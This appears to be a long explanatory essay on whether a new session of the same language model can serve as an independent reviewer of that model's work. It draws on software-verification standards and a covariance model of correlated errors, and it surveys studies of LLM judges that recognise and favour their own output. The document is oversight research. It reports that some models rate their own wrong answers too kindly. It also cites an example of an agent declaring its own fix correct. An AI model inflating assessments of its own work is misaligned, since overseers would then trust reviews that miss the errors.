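# Whether a fresh instance of the author model is an independent reviewer

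## What does it mean for a reviewer to be independent?

People use large language models to write software, documents and analyses faster than anyone can check by hand, and many have a model do part of the checking too. They often open a new session of the model that did the work, give it the result without the earlier conversation, and ask it to find faults. The value of this review depends on how independent the new session is of the original one.

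In a simple example, an employee writes a specification for a function that takes two dates and a list of public holidays and returns the number of business days between the dates, leaving out Saturdays, Sundays and the listed holidays. A model (the author model) writes the function during a conversation in which it tries one design, drops it for another, and finally reports that the code works. The employee then opens a new session of the same model, pastes in the specification and the code, and asks what is wrong. This new session is a fresh instance of the author model, and the code is the artifact under review. This is a specification-only review, because the fresh instance gets the specification and the artifact but none of the author's conversation, reasoning or account of the work.

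Suppose the code has two faults. The first is that it counts the weekdays in the range and then subtracts the number of holidays on the list, so a holiday that falls on a Saturday lowers the total by one even though that Saturday was never counted. The second comes from the word "between". The code counts both the first and last days, so it treats a Friday and the following Monday as two business days apart. The company uses the function for delivery times and intended the answer to be one.

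### What two sessions of one model share

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training sets and that determine how the model responds. They don't change while people use the model. A response also depends on the context, which is all the text the model has before it in one session: the operator's standing instructions at the start (the system prompt), the user's messages, files, tool results and the model's own earlier turns. The software uses the weights and the context to compute a probability for each possible next fragment of text, picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. This random choice, called sampling, is why two sessions with identical input can produce different code. A session is one run of this process with its own context, and nothing from the conversation carries over to the next session unless a person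 or a memory feature transfers it.

The author and the fresh instance have the same weights and training data. They often have the same system prompt and tools too, because both run inside one product. The fresh instance lacks the conversation: the abandoned design, the reasoning for the one that replaced it, and the commitments the author made on the way. If the author wrote early on that it would subtract the holidays at the end, that statement stayed in its context at every later step, while the fresh instance starts without it.

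Other set-ups vary whether the reviewer shares the author's model and conversation. In same-session self-review, the author checks its work in the same conversation that produced it. Cross-model review uses a different model, usually from another developer.

| Set-up | Weights | Author's conversation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-session self-review | same | visible | visible |
| Specification-only review by a fresh instance | same | hidden | visible |
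| Artifact-only review by a fresh instance | same | hidden | hidden |
| Specification-only cross-model review | different | hidden | visible |

There are reasons both for and against showing the reviewer the specification. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the two approaches on 30 artifacts, including a business-day calculation, each with five planted errors. Fresh instances that received the original request along with the artifact reached an F1 score of 23.8%, and those that received only the artifact reached 28.6%. (F1 combines the share of planted errors that a review found with the share of its findings that were right.) The difference is not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and the reviewers with the request also ran as sub-agents, meaning helpers that another session starts, which may have affected their scores. Song conjectures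 that a reviewer with no requirements to check has to judge the work on its intrinsic quality. That may be true for a fault like the subtracted Saturday, which is wrong under any sensible specification, but a reviewer who hasn't seen the request can't question what "between" means in it.

### Independence in software verification

Engineers defined independence long before language models wrote code. Verification and validation (V&V) checks that software conforms to its requirements and serves its intended use. In independent V&V (IV&V), people separate from the developers do this checking. The 2004 edition of standard 1012, from the engineering association IEEE (2005), defines their independence by three parameters.

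Technical independence requires reviewers who took no part in the development. They should form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system solves it, because this "fresh viewpoint" helps them catch subtle errors that people too close to the solution overlook. They should also use their own test and analysis tools. They may share a tool with the developers, such as a compiler, if a separate version would be too expensive, but they must then test it for errors that could hide errors in the software.

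Managerial independence means that a separate organization is responsible for the review. The reviewers choose which parts to examine, how and when, and they report their findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means that someone outside the development organization controls the review budget, so that nobody can stop an inconvenient review by withholding money. NASA's *SWE-141*, an entry in its software engineering handbook, lists the same three parameters. IEEE (2025) has since published a newer edition of the standard, IEEE 1012-2024, whose title includes systems and hardware as well as software.

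The IEEE standard treats independence as a matter of degree. Its 2004 edition describes five forms of IV&V, which range from "classical," with rigorous independence on every parameter, to "embedded," with minimal independence on any. The classical form is generally required where a failure could cost lives. In internal IV&V, which falls between the two, the developer's own organization supplies the reviewers, preferably people who did not work on the software. IEEE regards their technical independence as compromised because they may miss the same errors as the developers by "using the same assumptions." The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) similarly describes internal teams as prone to errors of omission because reviewers and developers share an organization, an environment and a corporate culture. For technical independence,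 the Council wanted reviewers to reach their understanding of the problem "without influence from the development team" in every instance.

Civil aviation has a simpler rule. Under DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, the people who review, analyse and test the software must not be the people who wrote it. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) gives the purpose as reducing the risk of bias. The Forum for Aeronautical Software, an industry user group, reads a companion document on software tools the same way. According to its *Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective 5* (2024), the person who wrote the test cases for a tool at the two most demanding qualification levels should not be the person who developed the tool. The Forum's paper has no official force.

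The amount of independence DO-178C requires depends on how bad a failure would be. A report from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, reconstructs the argument implicit in the guidance. At Level B, the second most critical, it lists ten objectives that developers must show "with independence", including that the algorithms are accurate and that the source code complies with the low-level requirements, plus others for test coverage. Level A requires still more. The report also notes that DO-178C takes the software's requirements as given from outside, so a team can follow it faithfully and still correctly implement bad requirements. Specification-only review has the same limit. If the employee's specification leaves "between" open, a reviewer who checks the code against it may find nothing to object to.

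### Which of these a fresh instance could meet

Financial independence is easy to apply to a model, whose budget is the number of calls, the amount of text and the computing time that someone allows it. Managerial independence depends on who writes the review instruction, picks the files and receives the findings. If the employee does all this, a fresh instance has about as much managerial independence as an outside contractor. If the author's session launches the reviewer as a sub-agent, writes its instruction and passes on a summary of its findings, the author controls the whole review, and the arrangement is closer to IEEE's embedded form. In both cases, independence depends on how people set up the process, not on the model's weights.

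The DO-178C rule is harder to apply because it was written for people. A fresh instance is a different session from the developer but the same model, and the rule doesn't specify which of these should count. The question hardly arises with people, because a second engineer has different schooling, habits and memories of the project without anyone having to arrange it. A second session of the same model differs from the first only in lacking its memory of the project.

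Technical independence is the kind that a fresh instance may lack. The instance took no part in the development conversation, and it works out from the specification what the function should do, without influence from the author's account. That meets the literal requirements of IEEE and the National Research Council. But the same weights process the same specification, and if they read "between" the same way in nearly every session, the reviewer will reach the same understanding as the author. IEEE's warning about shared assumptions in internal teams fits this case better than it fits most human teams. So does its clause on shared tools, which requires a compiler used by both sides to pass its own test before reviewers rely on it. Here the author and reviewer share the weights that produce all their judgments.

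Human reviewers are arguably not independent in this strict sense either, since programmers learn from the same textbooks and stumble over the same hard cases. *Who Verifies the Builder?*, an October 2026 paper that adapts these ideas to software written by AI agents, cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently developed versions of a program still failed in correlated ways. The paper concludes that nominal independence does not imply statistical independence of failures, and adds that the verifier of an agent's work may share the agent's failure modes. A second engineer and a fresh instance therefore differ in their degree of independence, possibly by a large amount, and only measurement can settle how much.

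### Three meanings

The engineering definitions bundle together properties that usually travel together in people. For a fresh instance they need separating.

Independence can mean that the reviewer has no access to the author's reasoning. Anyone can check this by reading the reviewer's context. When some of that reasoning does reach the reviewer, it is usually through the work under review. For example, a code comment explaining that all holidays fall on weekdays exposes the reviewer to the author's mistaken assumption.

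Independence can also mean that the reviewer is impartial. A reviewer might rate the code too kindly because it appears in the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier turn, or because it is written in a style the reviewer favors. The second bias, called self-preference, can in principle persist in a new session. To detect partiality, an experimenter has to hold the quality of the work fixed, vary its authorship and see whether the ratings change.

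Independence can also mean that the reviewer's errors coincide with the author's no more often than they would by chance, a condition that can be written as a formula. A single review can't show this, because it is a property of the author and reviewer as a pair over many tasks.

*Models should verify each other*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, makes nearly the same distinctions in explaining why the builder of a change should not certify it. In its example, an agent fixes a bug that leaks data between customers, runs the tests and declares the fix correct. When the agent checks its own work, its original diagnosis anchors it, the blind spots of its model family still apply, and its helpful tone drifts toward approval. The slides present these points as design principles and give no measurements. Song instead divides independence into four kinds: context, temporal, structural and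 model. Context independence means the reviewer does not see the author's conversation. Structural independence means it does not defer to the author, which is close to impartiality. Temporal independence means it reviews in a single pass with no memory of earlier rounds. Model independence means only that the reviewer is a different model, and Song notes that this does not guarantee uncorrelated errors.

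A reviewer can have no access to the author's reasoning and still repeat the author's mistake, as the business-day function shows. Suppose the author model subtracts holidays that fall on weekends in one session out of twenty. This is a slip, an error that appears in some runs and not others, so a fresh instance will probably handle the holidays correctly and may well notice that the code does not. Now suppose the model takes "between" to include both end dates in nineteen sessions out of twenty. This is a systematic error. A fresh instance very likely reads the specification the same way and passes the function, even if it has seen none of the author's reasoning and has no bias toward the code. Reviewing is a different task from writing, and seeing the code may prompt a doubt that did not arise while the author wrote it, but nothing in the set-up makes that likely. A reviewer can also have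 different weights and still be exposed to the author's reasoning, as when a model from another developer is given the author's full transcript and asked whether it agrees.

Song's data give some empirical support for the separation. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number either found. Two artifact-only reviews by fresh instances overlapped by 52.2% on average. A fresh review and a same-session review overlapped by 59.9%, but they should have overlapped less than two fresh reviews if the conversation determined which errors the model could find. Changing the model did lower the overlap with the fresh instance, to 46.1% for GPT-5.4 and 36.5% for the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash.

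There are several reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The study is a single-author preprint, the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw model output, and Song discarded one run because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Overlap can also fall because one reviewer finds fewer errors. According to Song's logs, the author model planted the errors in dedicated sessions, so the experiment provides evidence about which errors two reviews notice, but doesn't show how often a fresh instance repeats a misreading that the author model made unprompted.

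## How can a reviewer's independence be measured?

People who rely on a reviewer need to know how many of the author's errors will get past it. We can count them by treating the specification as a list of requirements, each of which the author either meets or gets wrong. For the business-day function, how to treat weekend holidays is one requirement and what "between" means is another. An escaped error is a requirement that the author gets wrong and the reviewer passes. The quantity to measure is the share of all requirements that are escaped errors.

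### The covariance formula

Let a(x) be the chance that the author model errs on requirement x in a new session, and let m(x) be the chance that the reviewer misses the error if there is one. The value of a(x) is low for a slip and close to 1 for a systematic error. The chance that an error on x escapes review is a(x)m(x), and the average of this over all requirements is written E[am].

A quick estimate would multiply the two averages instead. If the author errs on 10% of requirements and the reviewer misses 10% of errors, 1% should escape. The covariance of a and m is the amount by which this estimate is wrong:

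Cov(a, m) = E[am] − E[a]E[m]

Moving the product to the other side gives the share of escaped errors:

E[am] = E[a]E[m] + Cov(a, m)

The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss errors on the requirements where the author tends to make them, and negative if the reviewer catches errors better on those requirements than on others. A reviewer is independent of the author, in the sense used here, when the covariance is zero.

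The formula adapts a model that Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, built for systems that run several versions of a program and take a majority vote. The model assumes a population of programmers who write to one specification without communicating, and θ(x) is the proportion whose programs fail on input x. Two random programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this is the product E[θ]² plus the variance of θ. If some inputs are harder than others, the variance is positive, so even programs written in complete isolation fail together at a higher rate than the product E[θ]².

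Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition, each lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another, with probability 0.6. If the conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, because they share the condition. The effect can be much larger in software. In one example, each program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough for the vote to fail on fewer than one input in a billion, but with the uneven difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee assumed, seventeen were needed.

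For review, the author's chance of making an error, a, replaces one θ, and the reviewer's chance of missing it, m, replaces the other. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes the same substitution for software written and checked by models, and points out that the same reviewer can be independent of one author and correlated with another. If a fresh instance's chance of missing each error equals the author's chance of making it (m = a), the covariance becomes a variance and can't be negative, so the fresh instance can at best match an independent reviewer.

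Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own hard inputs, so the covariance of difficulty between methods replaces the variance. When the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the programs fail together less often than if their failures were independent. How often this happens in practice is unclear. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment and a negative one only in a "rather contrived" case with seeded errors. They conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence between versions because they can't assume it is absent.

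The closest precedent for review comes from railway signalling. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to fault finding. In the experiment they used, 27 students read code and 36 ran tests on two programs, each with eight seeded faults. On one program, code readers missed 44.0% of the faults on average and testers missed 49.3%. If their misses were independent, one reader and one tester together would miss 21.7%, but the figure calculated from the data was 17.9%. For two code readers, the calculated figure was 25.3%, against 19.4% under independence. On the other program, the covariance between reading and testing was slightly positive, yet a reader and a tester still did better than two readers or two testers. Eight faults per program is a small sample, but two code readers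 are a fair analogue for two sessions of one model, since the members of each pair apply the same procedure and find the same faults hard.

### A worked example

Suppose the author model errs with probability 0.02 on 90% of requirements, the easy ones, and with probability 0.92 on the other 10%. Its average error rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 0.11. Suppose also that a fresh instance misses errors with the same probabilities, so that m = a. If the author's errors and the reviewer's misses were independent, an error would escape review on 0.11 × 0.11, or 1.21%, of requirements. The actual figure is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.92², or 8.5%. The reviewer therefore misses 8.5/11, or 77%, of the author's errors.

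A second model might have the same averages but partly different weaknesses. Suppose 5% of requirements are hard for both models, 5% are hard only for the author, 5% are hard only for the second model, and 85% are easy for both. When the second model reviews the author's work, errors escape review on 4.45% of requirements, a little over half the earlier figure. If the models shared no hard requirements, errors would escape on only 0.40%. This is lower than the rate under independence, so the covariance would be negative.

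The assumption that m = a is extreme, because a reviewer may catch a mistake that it would have made itself. If the fresh instance is half as likely to miss an error as the author is to make it, on every requirement, then m = a/2 and 4.25% escape. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) offers the more pessimistic hypothesis that when author and reviewer come from one model family and have no external specification, their joint miss rate approaches the miss rate of either one alone, which would be nearly 11% in this example. Sharing weights does not by itself establish this hypothesis.

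| Reviewer | Average miss rate over all requirements, E[m] | Share of the author's errors missed | Escaped errors | Ratio to independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, equally able | 11% | 11% | 1.21% | 1.0 |
| Fresh instance, m = a | 11% | 77% | 8.5% | 7.0 |
| Fresh instance, m = a/2 | 5.5% | 39% | 4.25% | 7.0 |
| Second model, half the hard requirements shared | 11% | 40% | 4.45% | 3.7 |
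| Second model, no hard requirements shared | 11% | 3.6% | 0.40% | 0.3 |
| Weak reviewer that misses half of all errors at random | 50% | 50% | 5.5% | 1.0 |

The last column shows the escaped errors divided by E[a]E[m]. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls this quotient the coincident-failure ratio. It equals the reviewer's miss rate on the author's own errors divided by its miss rate on errors planted independently of the author.

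### What common measures can show

Researchers often measure the overlap between two reviewers' findings with the Jaccard index, as Song did. The index depends heavily on how many errors each reviewer finds. Two independent reviewers who each find 80% of the errors will overlap by 67%, while two who each find 30% will overlap by 18%. Whether an overlap of 52%, like the one between Song's fresh reviews, is high or low depends on the detection rates. The index also leaves out the author, so it can't show whether the errors both reviewers missed are the ones the author tends to make.

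Other measures compare models that do the same task instead of having one review the other. The simplest is the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) notes that two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on at least 81% of items by chance. An existing measure called error consistency corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the difference by its largest possible value. If the second model in the example had written the function itself and erred as often as it misses errors, it and the author would agree on 87% of requirements, but chance would account for 80%, so error consistency would be only 0.33. The paper builds on error consistency with its own measure, CAPA, which also uses the probabilities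 that models assign to each answer and does not count two different wrong answers as agreement.

For programs, researchers can count shared test failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compares that count with the number expected by chance. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T. Two programs that each fail 20 of 100 tests should therefore share four failures, and sharing twelve would be about five standard deviations above that. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a similar test on 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

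These calculations treat every test as equally hard, so part of the excess may come from inputs that any programmer would find difficult. Tieman and Markou (2026) correct for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They had 38 models answer each question five times. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to that question coincide anyway, and counted only the agreement beyond that. A team that wants to predict how many errors a reviewer will miss should leave shared difficulty in, because the errors it causes reviewers to miss still count. A team choosing between a fresh instance and another model should subtract it, because the team needs to know how much more often one pair's errors coincide than other pairs' errors do.

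Shared failures are still indirect evidence about review, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and a model that makes an error when writing may notice it when reading. Recording only which items a reviewer got wrong creates a similar problem. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of models that audit code, acknowledges that its records don't include what the auditors claimed, so they can't show that repeated errors on an item are the same error.

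The false acceptance rate comes closest to what a team needs. Measured on the author's own errors, it is E[am]/E[a], the share of those errors that the reviewer passes. A team also needs the false rejection rate, because a reviewer that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero.

### Independence and ability

A low false acceptance rate doesn't show that a reviewer is independent. In the table, the fresh instance with m = a/2 misses 39% of the author's errors and the second model that shares half the hard requirements misses 40%, a difference too small for a trial of ordinary size to detect. The fresh instance shares all the author's weaknesses but catches more errors everywhere, while the second model does well because its weaknesses are partly different. An independent reviewer can also be a poor one. The weak reviewer in the last row has no correlation with the author, yet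 it misses more errors than either the fresh instance or the second model.

*Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026) measured a similar pattern when two models from one family, Qwen-7B and Qwen-14B, and a DeepSeek model decided which code repairs to accept. When each model accepted 70% of the repairs, 4.1% of those Qwen-14B accepted were wrong, compared with 24.0% for DeepSeek. The two Qwen models tended to accept the same faulty repairs, with a correlation of 0.64, though this estimate is imprecise (95% interval 0.10 to 0.94). The correlation between Qwen-14B and DeepSeek was 0.02. DeepSeek was therefore more independent of Qwen-14B than Qwen-7B was, but much worse than Qwen-14B at rejecting faulty repairs. When the models accepted 75% of the repairs, all three pairs accepted the same faulty ones more often than chance predicts, so dependence also varies with how strict the reviewers are.

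Comparing reviewers on one author model's work can't separate independence from capability. Song gave every reviewer artifacts from the same author model, which made the comparison even, but acknowledges this limitation. Adding a second author model solves the problem. Models A and B each write solutions, then each reviews both sets in new sessions. If B is simply the better reviewer, it will miss fewer errors in both sets. If shared weaknesses matter, each model will do relatively worse on its own errors. With the example's numbers, where each model shares half its hard requirements with the other, each would miss 77% of its own errors and 40% of the other's.

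### A trial that a team could run

A team could start with tasks from its own work and write tests for the intended behavior before any model sees them. Someone who knows the purpose of each task should settle the ambiguous requirements. For the business-day function, one test must check that Friday to Monday counts as one day. If the author model wrote the tests from the specification, it might well build the same misreading into them. A model judge can't replace the tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same one.

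Next, the author model does each task in several separate sessions, such as ten. How often it fails a requirement gives an estimate of a(x) and separates slips from systematic errors. The team then gives the resulting artifacts to several reviewers, including a fresh instance and at least one other model, with the same instruction, tools and computing budget. Each reviewer checks each artifact in several new sessions, which gives an estimate of m(x). The team must include correct artifacts to measure false rejection, and should compare reviewers at similar false rejection rates. A review counts as a catch only if it identifies the actual error. Otherwise, a reviewer that objects to the variable names in a faulty program would get credit for finding the fault.

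Repeated sessions on a few tasks can make the evidence look stronger than it is. When *Looping Is Not Reliability* collapsed 2,700 code revisions into 617 distinct combinations of task and code, the share of wrong repairs among those Qwen-14B accepted rose from 4.1% to 38.7%. The uncertainty therefore depends mostly on the number of different tasks. With 100 author errors from 100 different tasks, a measured miss rate of 77% has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from 40% but not from 70%.

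Planting faults in correct programs would take less work, since the team then knows where every fault is. But planted faults may not resemble the author's own errors. If the team spreads them evenly over the requirements, it measures E[m], the average miss rate. In the example, the fresh instance with m = a and the second model with half the hard requirements shared would each miss 11% of the planted faults. The team would therefore rate them equal, although the fresh instance misses 77% of the author's real errors and the second model misses 40%.

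Planted faults are still useful as a comparison group, because the coincident-failure ratio needs errors that don't come from the author, but they must be about as hard to notice as real ones. If they are cruder, every reviewer will do better on them than on the author's errors, and the ratio will falsely indicate a correlation. Real errors by a different author model partly avoid this problem. If real errors are too rare, a team can follow Littlewood and colleagues, whose railway programs contained faults researchers had found at signalling contractors. For a test of a fresh instance, the planted faults would have to come from the author model's past work.

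## Do models recognize and favor their own work?

A reviewer can pass a faulty artifact because it misses the fault or because it rates the work as a whole too kindly. Self-preference, a model's bias toward its own output, would lead a fresh instance to make the second mistake. Researchers have asked whether models have this bias and whether it depends on self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own output from other text.

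### Recognition and preference in summaries

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models recognize and favor their own news summaries. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 1,000 articles from each of two collections that include human-written summaries, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. In the pairwise test, they showed a model one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person, both unlabeled. They asked it in separate prompts which summary it had written and which was better. In the individual test, they showed the model a single summary and asked it either to say whether it had written the summary or to rate it from one to five.

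Swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers ran every pair in both orders and averaged the model's confidence. GPT-4 then identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The other two models also scored above 50% overall, but Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. When the models judged a single summary, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance, and it was strongly biased toward answering that it hadn't written the summary, even when it had.

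The models also preferred their own summaries. Without bias, the rate at which model A prefers its own summaries to model B's and the rate at which B prefers its own to A's should add up to 1, because both models judge the same pairs of summaries. The sum was higher than 1 for every pair of models.

To test whether recognition causes preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify the correct author in pairs of summaries from 500 articles. Both models then recognized their own summaries more than 90% of the time. They also preferred those summaries more strongly than before, and the relationship between recognition and preference scores was nearly linear across the fine-tuned models.

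The straight-line relationship between self-recognition and self-preference doesn't show which causes the other. If a model labels whichever summary it rates higher as its own, its preference would look like recognition. To test this, Panickssery and colleagues checked whether training had improved the models' summaries, and found that evaluators slightly preferred the old ones. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the lengths or vowel counts of two texts, and these models fell on the same line. The researchers count this as a control for side effects of training, but it could equally mean that something other than recognition changes both scores. For example, training made the models more confident in their choices between two texts, and both scores measure confidence.

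In another experiment, the researchers labeled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary labeled as their own, but the swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2. So authorship labels can change a rating, at least for some models and texts, though a fresh instance normally gets no such label. The researchers say that the correlation does not prove their hypothesis, and that proof would require tools for inspecting a model's internal workings that did not yet exist.

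### A preference for probable text

A model could favor its own text without recognizing it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favor text that is probable under their own weights. They measured this with perplexity. For a text of n fragments t₁ to tₙ that follows a prompt x, perplexity is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gives each fragment after everything before it. If the model gives every fragment a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. A model's own output tends to have low perplexity for that model, because the model produced it by picking probable fragments.

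The researchers used a dataset of 33,000 dialogues, each with responses from two models and a human verdict on which was better. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. For three models the difference was negative, meaning they underrated their own responses.

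The researchers then compared judges' verdicts with perplexity for the six models whose probabilities they could obtain. Most of the six favored the response with the lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. At equal perplexity, most of the six favored another model's text about as much as their own. This is the main evidence that familiarity matters and authorship does not. But GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias, was not among the six, so this explanation remains untested on it. Additional runs with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same dependence on perplexity.

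Perplexity is probably only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared a judge's preferences with perplexity for pairs of answers in English and Chinese and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4. For the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

Neither account requires memory of writing the text. Perplexity depends on the weights, the prompt and the text, and a fresh instance that receives the specification and the artifact has all three. A fresh instance would also retain a learned ability to recognize its own style. The experiments on summaries and dialogues had the judge rate text outside the conversation that produced it, so their results apply directly to fresh instances. Clearing the context removes self-attribution bias, which depends on the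 work appearing as the rater's own earlier turn. It can't remove a preference stored in the weights, but it may weaken one. For example, if the author reached an unusual design only after a long discussion, a fresh instance that starts from the specification alone may assign the code a much lower probability.

### Preferring oneself for good reason

A model that writes better answers than other models should prefer its own. This justified preference is hard to separate from bias in summaries and dialogues, since nobody can prove which of two decent summaries is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore used tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short Python programs with tests (MBPP+). Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each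 judged their own answers against those of seven other models.

Models that solved more problems were also better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. They also chose their own answers more often, and those answers were usually correct. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

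The two figures are compatible because strong models are rarely wrong. Suppose a judge faces 100 problems on which one answer is right and the other wrong, and its own answer is right on 95. If it votes for itself on all 95 and on four of the other five, 96% of its votes for itself are correct, yet it also votes for itself in 80% of the cases where it is wrong. The second percentage matters more for a reviewer, whose job is to find errors. Across the judges, this percentage tended to rise with ability, most clearly on mathematics and factual questions.

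*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to open-ended tasks by having three other strong models vote on each pair of answers. A judge's score is the share of wins it gives itself minus the share the panel gives it. Qwen2.5-72B awarded itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama-3.1-70B, but the panel awarded it 54.5%, so by this measure it did not favor itself. The panel is an imperfect standard, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 sampled items.

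By this score, larger models were less biased. Qwen2.5-14B overrated itself by 2.1 points and Qwen2.5-0.5B by 41.7. This appears to contradict the results on checkable tasks because the score averages over all answers, and a strong model has few inferior answers to overrate. The score also counts poor judgment as bias. If the panel gives a weak model 10% of the wins and the model chooses at random, it will give itself 50% and appear to have a 40-point bias, even though authorship didn't affect its choices.

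Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. When a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, they replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer from another model and ask again. If the judge votes for the substitute just as often, it was having trouble with the question and authorship made no difference. They define self-preference as the average of

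s(own wrong answer) − s(another model's wrong answer)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for that answer over the same reference answer. They applied this control in repeats of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded the control. The table gives the results for three judges.

| Judge | Task | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers, in points |
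|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Code | 25.8% | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Mathematics | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Code | 38.7% | 9.0 |
| GPT-4 | Summaries, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4 | Summaries, XSUM | 47.2% | −22.8 |

The last two rows show the results of repeating the experiment on news summaries, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was better. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for those of other models, so little of the original finding holds for GPT-4. But on code, seven of eleven judges still showed a statistically significant bias toward their own work, of between 1.0 and 10.3 points. Some of the estimates rest on few cases because good models make few errors. For example, the mathematics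 figure for Qwen2.5-72B comes from 20 problems.

The substitute answer might be wrong in a more obvious way than the judge's own, which would inflate the excess. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results. This is close to an ideal test of impartiality because the error stays the same and only the author changes.

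The roughly 90% of the bias that the control removes is still a problem for a team that uses a fresh instance as a reviewer. It consists largely of votes for wrong answers to questions that the judge itself got wrong. In the covariance formula, the reviewer's miss rate m is high where the author's error rate a is high, so the reviewer misses errors whether or not it favors its own work. With the control, these failures count as shared weakness, which needs a different fix from favoritism.

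The two groups also disagree about whether reasoning before judging reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges that reasoned at length before voting backed their own errors less often. With their control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning helped in some cases, but that Qwen models tended to favor their own work more when they used it.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) held quality constant in another way. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored responses by 20 other models to 100 prompts, and the researchers treated two responses as equal if their average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. Each of the 20 models then compared its own responses with equal ones from other models, seeing each pair in both orders, and the researchers measured how often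 it chose its own both times. They subtracted a baseline from this rate, which was how often the model chose a designated response both times when the two responses came from other models.

Eight models favored their own responses, nine favored other models' responses, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3% against a baseline of 42.2%. Depending on the model, a fresh instance may therefore underrate or overrate the author's work.

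The baseline probably does not also cancel a judge's general taste in style, though Yang and colleagues argue that it does. It counts each pair of outside responses from both sides, so it should equal half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for indecision and for a habit of choosing the first option. A judge that both favors and writes bulleted answers would still appear to prefer its own work.

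### Models judging their own code

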